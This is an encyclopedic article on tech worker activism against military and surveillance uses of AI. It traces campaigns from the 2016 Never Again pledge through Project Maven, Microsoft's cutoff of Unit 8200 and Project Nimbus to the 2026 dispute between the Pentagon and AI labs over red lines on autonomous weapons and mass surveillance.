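# Tech worker activism against military and surveillance uses of AI

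## Who organised, against what, and by what means

In tech worker activism against military and surveillance uses of AI, employees and contractors of technology companies try to keep what they build from being used for war, border enforcement and mass surveillance, or at least to gain some say in how it is used. Most of the disputes concern contracts that large American companies, especially Google, have with the US military, the US immigration agencies and the government of Israel. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 44 US organisers, describes how groups such as Computer People for Peace protested against the Vietnam War at computing conferences, before these companies existed. The present wave began in the weeks after Donald Trump first won the presidency.

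The movement's first document was the Never Again pledge, which a group of tech workers put online on 13 December 2016. During his campaign, Trump had spoken of a database of Muslims and of mass deportations. Signers promised not to help build databases that would let the US government target people by race, religion or national origin, and not to facilitate mass deportations. They also promised to press their companies to collect less data, destroy high-risk datasets and encrypt more. If they found misuse, they would first try to correct it with colleagues and managers. If that failed, they would speak out publicly and blow the whistle without endangering users. Signers with the authority to do so would use every legal defence, and the rest would resign rather than comply.

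About 60 people had signed the neveragain.tech pledge when it went up, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, and nearly 3,000 had signed by the time it closed, most of them in the first week. The organisers then stopped publishing names because checking each signature by hand was wearing out the volunteers, as they explained in the site's *Where to go from here*.

Workers who signed the neveragain.tech pledge made a promise about their own labour and demanded nothing of their employers. A company did not have to reply, and it could give the refused task to somebody else. By contrast, an employer can grant or refuse a demand, so outsiders can later check what happened. The organisers understood the difference and called the pledge "a personal, individual commitment". They reasoned, in neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*, that people who promise in public are more likely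 to follow through, and that their peers can then hold them to it. Such a promise affects an employer only if many people keep it and the company cannot easily replace them. The pledge was also about databases more than AI and, unlike later campaigns, named no contract.

### The forms of action

Workers have used seven main methods, which run roughly from least to most demanding for the person who uses them. A pledge requires only a signature, though the Never Again organisers warned that signers risked harassment and losing their jobs. A petition goes to the employer, and its signers get some protection from their numbers. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that Google workers delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in July 2026. That petition concerned layoffs, but workers have also petitioned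 against military contracts.

Workers who leak information face no consequences unless their employer traces the leak. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Google employees leaked information to the press about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, and signed an open letter only after the news reports. A public letter takes the dispute outside the company, and its writers sometimes withhold their names to protect themselves. In October 2021, Google and Amazon workers published an anonymous letter against Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's $1.2 billion cloud and AI contract with the two companies.

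Walkouts and sit-ins show who is protesting, and they interrupt work. In the largest, the Google Walkout of November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had already tried a smaller protest, using sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April.

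A union drive comes last because workers who plan to stay at the company must remain exposed for months or years. DeepMind staff in London voted for one in May 2026.

The ranking is rough. Being identified as the source of a leak can end a career faster than signing a union card, and the same act is riskier for some workers than for others. Sum and colleagues point out that US work visas such as the H-1B tie a foreign engineer's immigration status to the employer. An engineer on such a visa who is dismissed could lose the right to remain in the country as well as their pay.

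### The organisations behind the campaigns

Most campaigns form around one contract and fade with it. A few organisations carry people and know-how from one dispute to the next.

The Tech Workers Coalition began in 2014, when Rachel Melendes, a cafeteria worker and labour organiser, and Matt Schaefer, an engineer, held meetings in members' apartments. It first worked on behalf of hotel and cafeteria staff. After the 2016 election it turned to engineers as well, and in January 2017 it led about 70 people in a protest at the data company Palantir over surveillance work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). KQED reported that it later helped organise a rally for Salesforce workers who objected to their company's dealings with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

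The Tech Workers Coalition trains and connects people but says it is not a union. It counts salespeople and ride-share drivers as tech workers, alongside software engineers. It still recruits over military uses of technology. In KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026), Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager, says he kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza in 2023, and then joined. Figures for the coalition's size are old. About 500 people used its messaging tool in late 2017. It was still active in October 2026, when it held a conference in New York.

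The Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, went public in January 2021 with just over 200 members, according to Fortune (2021). It belongs to the Communications Workers of America, a national union that had started a recruiting drive in tech the year before. Under US law, a union normally gains the right to bargain by winning a majority of a workplace. The Alphabet union is a minority union, which represents those who choose to join and pay dues, and it cannot compel Google to negotiate a contract for all its staff. Temporary and contract workers may join, and dues are 1 percent of pay.

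Alphabet Workers Union's *Frequently asked questions* puts the union's membership at more than 1,100. That number may be out of date, since the page still places the union in Local 1400 of its parent union, CWA, which listed it as Local 9009 in 2026. Either way, the membership is small compared with Alphabet's well over 100,000 employees. Small groups of contractors in the union have bargaining rights. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal body that enforces US labour law, found that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain with union members at its contractor Accenture, according to The Stand's *NLRB affirms Google’s obligation to bargain* (2026).

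The union also campaigns on issues other than military work. Its main campaign in 2026 was for job security, and in November it objected to Google bundling AI tools with Search in schools, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*.

Unlike employees, outside groups can attack a company by name without fear of dismissal. Mijente, a Latino political organisation, ran the #NoTechForICE campaign against companies with immigration-enforcement contracts. Such groups have no labour to withhold, so they have needed allies inside the companies.

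### The argument, and what workers ask for

Behind very different campaigns lies much the same argument. In premises it runs:

1. People who build a system share responsibility for the end uses they could have foreseen.
2. General-purpose AI hides those end uses from its builders, because the same model or cloud service goes to every customer.
3. Nobody can act on a responsibility without knowing what the work is for and being able to decline it.
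4. So employers owe their workers knowledge of end uses and a right to refuse.

The Never Again pledge relied on the first premise when it cited IBM's part in the Holocaust. Interviews provide some evidence for the second. *Thinking Upstream* (2023), a paper on AI supply chains, describes developers early in the chain who thought their product too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, and later ones who felt unable to fix the problems they had inherited. Liguori's case also supports the second premise. Her own project was about routing electricity efficiently. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she says she came to describe it as "building the nice face of the devil" because colleagues talked about all the good they were doing and never mentioned Nimbus.

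The first two premises conflict. If the technology hides its end uses, builders could not foresee them, and it is hard to see why they should share the blame. The best reply is probably that workers can foresee the kind of use without knowing the particular one. Breese reports that the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from shutting off service or denying it to particular government bodies. An engineer who knows about these terms can tell that the seller has given up control over who uses the product. Google answers that the work is not directed at sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. If that is right, the argument no longer applies to Nimbus, but workers outside the project have little means of checking.

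The step to the conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because a worker who learns of a bad use can meet the responsibility by resigning, which requires no new right. A right to refuse and keep the job depends on a further premise, that people should not have to lose their livelihood to keep a clear conscience. Many would accept this, but it is a claim about fair employment and needs its own defence.

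Another objection is that nobody elected the engineers, and that in a democracy voters and courts decide what the army may do. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) offers a partial answer. It argues that governments gain power from strong AI companies and so have little incentive to restrain them, but that pressure from workers might do so instead. This is a reason to doubt that governments will restrain the companies, but it doesn't show that engineers would do it better.

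Workers have made four demands based on this argument, and a company can meet one while ignoring the rest. The most concrete is to cancel a contract, as workers asked in the Nimbus letter. Anyone can see whether the company has complied, but it can still sign a similar contract the next year.

Within months of the Maven dispute, news broke of Dragonfly, Google's secret project for a censored Chinese search engine. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes two Google employees who complained that fighting each dubious project in turn was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A red line, meaning a stated use that the company will refuse for any customer, would also cover future contracts, but the company writes and interprets it and can delete it.

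Disclosing end uses directly addresses the second premise. Disclosure alone doesn't stop any of those uses, and it conflicts with classified work, where the customer forbids it.

The right of an individual to opt out is closest in spirit to the Never Again pledge. It is also the easiest for a company to grant, since other people will still do the work. It may satisfy an engineer who wants to avoid complicity, but it will not satisfy one who wants the bombing or the deportations to stop.

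### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- December 2016: Tech workers publish the Never Again pledge.
- January 2017: The Tech Workers Coalition leads a protest at Palantir over its work for ICE.
- April 2018: Some 3,000 Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven.
- June 2018: Google says it will not renew the Maven contract and publishes its AI Principles.
- Summer 2018: Salesforce workers object to their company's business with CBP.
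- August 2018: Google employees circulate a letter against Dragonfly.
- October 2018: Google drops out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract.
- November 2018: The Google Walkout.
- November 2019: Google fires four employees, one of whom had protested against its business with CBP.
- January 2021: The Alphabet Workers Union launches.
- October 2021: Google and Amazon workers publish their letter against Project Nimbus.
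- April 2024: Google workers in the campaign No Tech for Apartheid hold sit-ins over Nimbus.
- 2025: Microsoft workers in No Azure for Apartheid protest against the company's services to the Israeli military.
- April 2026: Google announces its classified AI contract with the Pentagon.
- May 2026: DeepMind staff in London vote to unionise.
- June 2026: A Google director resigns over the Pentagon contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.
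- October 2026: Liguori resigns from DeepMind.

A concession that follows a protest in this list was not necessarily caused by it, as the first entry shows. The ACLU wrote that the Never Again activism "proved effective", because within days Apple, Google and Uber said they would not help build a Muslim registry. But Twitter had already refused by 2 December, before the pledge existed, to judge by an Intercept headline listed in the Software Ethics Casebook's *Never Again pledge*. The advocacy group CREDO Action was pressing the same companies that week, and was holding up Facebook and Twitter as the example to follow, according to Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry* (2016). Executives of several of these firms also met Trump the day after the pledge came out, with reporters watching. Any of these pressures, or all of them together, could have moved a company. The companies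 also gave up little by refusing, since there was no registry work to turn down. The ACLU was not a neutral judge, because it had since hired Leigh Honeywell, the pledge's lead organiser.

The pledge may still have mattered. Finding out would involve learning what executives said to each other, whether companies without protests behaved differently, and whether the concession lasted once it became expensive.

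A timeline also records what reached the news, which is a poor measure of how much workers organised. Clarissa Redwine, co-author of a book on tech labour, says in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) that organising in the industry reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025. The Google sit-ins, among the most visible protests on the list, took place in that period.

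## What happened to the contracts that workers protested

### Project Maven

Project Maven is the closest the movement has come to a clear victory. The Pentagon wanted machine learning to help analysts review footage from its 1,100 drones and so improve the targeting of air strikes on the Islamic State. Google won part of the work in September 2017 and, The Intercept reported, tried to conceal the deal by going through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor.

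Gizmodo and The Intercept exposed Google's work on Project Maven in March 2018, and in April employees wrote to Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 employees signed the letter, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). They wanted Google to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", a phrase that the magazine In These Times quoted in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition.

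Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract. On 31 May 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The next morning Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google did not promise to refuse other military AI work, and the AI Principles it published a week later fell short of the ban the signers had asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract expired in March 2019, rather than cancelling it.

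No court or regulator was pushing Google out, and the customer wanted it to stay, so the pressure to leave came from the press, academics and staff. Castelino credits the internal protest, and Google probably would not have left without it, though the employees would have had little to organise around if the story had stayed secret. It is harder to judge how much the money mattered. Alphabet took in about $137 billion in 2018, so even $250 million a year would have been under 0.2 percent of its revenue. But Google's cloud business had only recently passed $1 billion a quarter, so the same sum was perhaps 6 percent of revenue for Greene's division. Still, the $250 million was a forecast, which is easier for a company to give up than income it already has.

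The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Amazon and Microsoft took subcontracts, and Palantir became the main supplier. In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to extend its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system combines data feeds and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. It is much broader than the image analysis Google had worked on.

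*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System by September 2026, twice as many as in January. Most of that growth came after the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley was promoting the system, and the figure doesn't show how many of those strikes would have happened without it.

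Maven would also be harder to stop now. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 its deputy secretary ordered officials to make the system a formal programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Staff also use it for logistics and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a wider licence for the Marines from 1 October.

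### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Hossam Nasr worked on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and helped start No Azure for Apartheid after learning that the Israeli military used Azure. The group wanted Microsoft to cut its ties to Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. In October 2024 Nasr organised a vigil on the Microsoft campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired Nasr by phone the next day, Nasr told In These Times.

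Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. In April an employee interrupted a speech at Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event, and the company fired that employee and another protester. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced the result of a review, which it said it had begun because employees and the public were worried about the media reports. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft also conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

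On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it was unclear how much of that belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes.

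Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate what it called "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's account and that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He added that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

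The protests escalated between those two dates. Demonstrators camped at the headquarters in Redmond, and on 26 August seven people occupied Smith's office. Police made 25 arrests in eight days, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*. Microsoft fired four of the protesters that week, citing serious breaches of policy. This brings the number of dismissals described here to seven.

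The order of events helps separate the effects of the protests from those of the reporting. Months of protest, together with the AP's more general story, produced a review that cleared the company. The Guardian's article named a unit, a product and a place, and Microsoft acted on it within about seven weeks. Microsoft announced the second inquiry before the August encampment and the sit-in, so neither can have caused it. They may still have affected what the company did with the findings. Smith thanked the Guardian and did not mention the protesters, but this is weak evidence about their influence, since he was unlikely to credit people who had just occupied his office.

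The reporting and the protests also overlapped. The Guardian drew on leaked Microsoft documents, and the leaker may well have been an employee. Smith addressed the announcement to staff and wrote that many of them cared about the subject. Microsoft also faced a third pressure, because data stored in the Netherlands exposed it to European law, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) explains. The article most likely determined when Microsoft acted and which services it cut, while the protests made the story harder to ignore. Microsoft probably would not have cut off the services in 2025 without the article, but it might still have done so without the protests.

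In a letter published in October, rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). In December, shareholders voted down a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks.

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's dealings with the defence ministry. The company closed the Covington inquiry on 4 June. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, list what it promised:

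- tougher review before it signs national security contracts
- closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances
- repeated checks on use in conflict zones
- better training on its acceptable-use rules
- wider channels for employees to report concerns, including anonymously

The reporting channels give workers a safer way to raise concerns, but no right to refuse the work. The investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the stored data, because the company said customer privacy required this.

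Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, Azure and AI services such as translation, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. The campaign has so far failed to make Microsoft cut all ties, as its organisers said in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). However, The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the ministry wants a smaller contract when the current one ends in late 2026, having moved much of its computing to Amazon and Google.

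### The other disputes

| Dispute | Demand and outcome | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly, Google, 2018 | About 1,400 employees demanded transparency about the censored search engine, and others later asked Google to cancel it. Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project. | Google had no customer to let down and no revenue yet. Vice President Mike Pence had also told it to stop. |
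| JEDI, Microsoft, 2018 | Anonymous employees asked Microsoft not to bid for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. It bid and won. | The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 amid a lawsuit from Amazon. Google had dropped out, citing its AI Principles and certifications it lacked. |
| Army headset, Microsoft, 2019 | Workers asked Microsoft to cancel a $479 million contract for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. It refused. | Chief executive Satya Nadella said Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Anduril, a weapons company, took the programme over in 2025, after years of technical trouble that explain the change better than the letter does. |
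| ICE, Microsoft, 2018 | More than 100 employees asked Microsoft to drop a $19.4 million contract. It kept it. | Nadella said the work was email, calendars and documents, and had no part in separating migrant families. |
| CBP, Salesforce, 2018 | Over 650 employees asked the company to reconsider its contract. It kept it and set up an office for the ethical use of technology. | The workers gained a procedure. RAICES, a charity for migrants, turned down $250,000 from Salesforce over the contract. |
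| Palantir's hosting, Amazon, 2018 | Workers asked Amazon to stop hosting Palantir, which served ICE. Amazon continued. | The demand was for Amazon to police a customer's customer, which is a larger step than ending its own sale. |
| Rekognition, Amazon, 2018–2021 | The same letter asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police. It paused those sales in June 2020 and extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. | The pause came two years after the letter and about two weeks after police killed George Floyd. IBM had left the market two days earlier, and researchers had published evidence of racial bias. |
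| ICE, Palantir, 2019 | More than 200 employees raised concerns with the chief executive. Palantir renewed. | Under pressure from campaigners, a large conference for women in computing dropped Palantir as a sponsor. ICE gave the company a further $30 million contract in 2025. |
| ICE, GitHub and Tableau, 2019 | Workers at both software companies asked for an end to sales to ICE. GitHub refused, and no cancellation at Tableau became public. | GitHub's contract was worth about $200,000. It offered $500,000 to charities and kept the contract. |
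| ICE and CBP, Chef, 2019 | Seth Vargo, a former employee, withdrew code that Chef's customers relied on. Within days Chef said it would let the contracts lapse. | The ICE contract was worth about $95,000 a year. Chef had first defended it. |
| Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon, since 2021 | Workers asked both companies to cancel. Neither has. | The reported ban on cutting off service, which covers boycotts too, leaves the companies little room to agree. |

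Israel, the customer for Nimbus, prepared for protest in advance. Google has said that the contract runs for seven years and that Israel can extend it to as many as 23. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that it also requires the companies to alert Israel secretly if a foreign court demands its data. The New York Times found that Google's lawyers had warned before the signing that Israel could use the services to violate human rights in the West Bank. The campaign No Tech for Apartheid, which grew out of the 2021 letter, aims to end the contract at both companies. In 2024 it collected pledges from more than 1,100 students and young workers not to take jobs at either company. Google responded to the campaign's sit-ins that spring mainly by firing employees.

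The Nimbus and Microsoft cases involved the same government customer, but Microsoft had no Nimbus contract, so it could enforce its ordinary terms of service against Unit 8200. Google and Amazon may have given up that right under Nimbus, though nobody has tested the terms in court.

Workers resumed protests over ICE in Trump's second term. In May 2025, thirteen former Palantir employees published a letter against the company's work for the administration. After an ICE agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, hundreds of workers from many companies signed a letter asking their chief executives to cancel ICE contracts and tell the White House to withdraw its agents from American cities. In February, more than 800 Google employees demanded that Google disclose and end its dealings with ICE and CBP. The American companies did not cancel contracts in the weeks that followed. The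 French consultancy Capgemini announced that it would sell the US subsidiary that worked for ICE, but French politicians had joined the unions in objecting, and the subsidiary brought in only about 0.4 percent of group revenue.

### What the successes share

Small revenue does not fully explain which contracts companies gave up. Chef and Capgemini lost little by ending theirs, and so did Google if one counts only the $9 million. But GitHub kept its ICE contract, which was also tiny, and offered charities more than twice what ICE paid. A company may refuse to drop even a small contract because it fears further demands, and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had its own ICE contract to protect.

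An expiring contract also helps, since a company can let it lapse without breaching it or paying damages. Google's Maven contract and Chef's contract both ended this way. Expiry doesn't guarantee that a company will leave, since GitHub and Palantir renewed their contracts, and a company can also leave mid-contract, as Microsoft did when it cut off Unit 8200.

Nearly every dispute had press coverage, so coverage alone explains little about which ones the workers won. What reporters revealed may matter more. In the Maven, Dragonfly and Unit 8200 cases, they exposed something that the company had hidden from its staff or that its headquarters said it had not known. Executives can
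 more easily drop a secret deal or project than a sale they have already defended in public. A public crisis seems to have decided the Rekognition dispute. But workers at Microsoft and Salesforce also sent their 2018 letters about ICE and CBP during a public outcry, over the separation of migrant families, and both companies kept their contracts.

Unlike the other protests, Vargo's deletion put pressure on Chef by immediately disrupting its paying customers' systems, whereas people who sign a letter only hint that they might stop work or leave. Few engineers are in a position to do what Vargo did, and an employee who tried might be sued.

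Any such pattern is tentative because it rests on about a dozen cases. Those cases are also only the ones that became public, so they leave out any success in which an executive quietly declined to bid because the staff would object.

### Does another supplier simply step in?

One objection to these protests is that if a company withdraws, the customer hires another and only the contractor changes. Maven fits this pattern well. The programme continued after Google left and became much larger under a company more willing to do military work. Google's departure may have delayed the programme or made it more expensive, but nobody has shown that it did. Google itself signed a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026.

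Israeli military officials told reporters that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before Microsoft cut it off and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities", according to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. The officials would probably have said this even if there had been damage. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

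Many workers reply that they are responsible for their own actions, even if someone else later does the same work. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy, who resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200, told colleagues that they build its technology and so have "the power and the responsibility". The Maven letter was also about what business Google should be in, and by that standard it worked for several years. The workers' reply seems right as a defence of the individual, but a worker whose aim was fewer air strikes has still failed if someone else does the work.

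The other reply is that a customer can replace a supplier only if another capable one is willing to sell, so workers should organise across the whole industry. This argument is stronger for cloud storage than for military software. Unit 8200 went to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store a whole population's phone calls, according to the intelligence sources whom Berger cites. Only a few companies can offer that much storage, and No Tech for Apartheid organises at two besides Microsoft. If staff at all three had won, the unit would have struggled to find another supplier. Palantir and Anduril, however, exist to sell military software and recruit people who want to build it. The campaign Purge Palantir therefore puts pressure on Palantir's customers, often together with employees in other industries who don't want their own firms to buy from it.

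## How companies' written commitments on AI changed

### Google's 2018 rules

Google answered the Maven letter's demand for a lasting policy with its AI Principles, which Pichai published on 7 June 2018. Besides seven general aims, such as safety and privacy, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, which Google would judge by weighing benefits against risks
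- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google said it would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

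It is unclear whether these rules would have barred Project Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage is not a weapon, so the weapons rule would apply only if the software's main purpose or use was to "directly facilitate" injury. The Pentagon wanted better targeting for air strikes, which suggests the rule would apply. But analysts would read the labels and officers would decide whether to strike, so Google could argue that its help was indirect. It could also dispute the purpose. Greene wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent", as Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* reported. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, found it unclear which weapons the "principal purpose" test covered.

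Maven was plainly surveillance, but the surveillance rule depends on norms that governments dispute. Peter Asaro, a professor who helped write an academics' letter against Maven, told Gizmodo that the norms on espionage and even drone surveillance were contested. He thought Maven should have raised problems for Google under some readings of the rule.

A lawyer who wanted to approve Maven could therefore have done so under both rules. Google's management seems to have read them that way too, since Greene said the company would complete the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", which would make little sense if the principles forbade the work. Still, vague rules can restrain a company that expects its staff to object, and Google cited the principles when it withdrew from the JEDI bidding.

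The effect of Google's AI Principles depended largely on who interpreted them, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the company to accept independent review. In March 2019 Google announced a weaker measure, an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders who could only give advice. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her over her record on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The employees had won quickly, in a dispute that cost Google no revenue, but the outcome left management as the sole judge of the AI Principles. The loss was probably small because the council had no power to enforce its advice.

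### The deletion of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version of the principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. Bloomberg established the change from screenshots of the old page, according to The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI* but did not mention the deleted pledge. They gave three main reasons:

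- AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used.
- Governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks that companies could follow.
- Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

Two of Google's four old rules survive in a weaker form. The company still promises to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights. It dropped the weapons and surveillance rules without replacing them.

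The reasons explain why Google wants to work with democratic governments, but the 2018 text already allowed much of that work. They do not explain why Google needed to be free to build weapons. The outside frameworks do not replace the earlier prohibitions. The framework from the US standards agency NIST, which Google named as a basis for its own reporting, is voluntary guidance on managing risk and does not list forbidden uses.

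### The AI labs turn to defence

Google's competitors had begun to loosen their rules a year earlier.

| Company | Change to its rules | Defence work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT | In January 2024 it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on developing weapons. | It agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones in December 2024 and won a Pentagon contract in June 2025. |
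| Anthropic, maker of Claude | In June 2024 it began making exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence. | It offered Claude to defence agencies through Palantir from November 2024 and won a Pentagon agreement in July 2025. |
| Meta | In November 2024 it opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, despite a general ban on military use. | It announced a partnership with Anduril on headsets for soldiers in May 2025. |
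| Google | In February 2025 it deleted its rules on weapons and surveillance. | It won a Pentagon contract in July 2025 and supplied the first model for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, in December. |

The three Pentagon awards were worth up to $200 million each. Officials planned to use OpenAI's models for tasks such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

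Few employees objected in public. About 200 people at DeepMind signed an internal letter against military contracts in May 2024, and some OpenAI staff questioned the Anduril deal on internal channels. Neither protest stopped the work, and no protest as large as the Maven letter followed. Employees may find it harder to organise against an edited usage policy than against a secret drone contract. There may also have been more dissent than outsiders could see.

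### The dispute of 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

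Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and defended both red lines in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, might one day "prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. The red line on autonomous weapons could therefore move as the technology improves. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven, agreed that no current language model belonged in such weapons.

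Workers at other companies took up the same two limits. By the evening of Amodei's statement, 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and asked their leaders to refuse together. The letter had nearly 900 signers by 10 March, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. A coalition that included the Alphabet Workers Union and No Tech for Apartheid went further, asking Google,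 Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and disclose their contracts with the immigration agencies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on the evening of 26 February that the company had the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal for classified work.

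The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) let the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the Pentagon from using them to direct autonomous weapons only where law or the Pentagon's own policy required human control. OpenAI argued that this was still a firm limit, because the contract referred to those rules as they stood when it was signed and the models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons.

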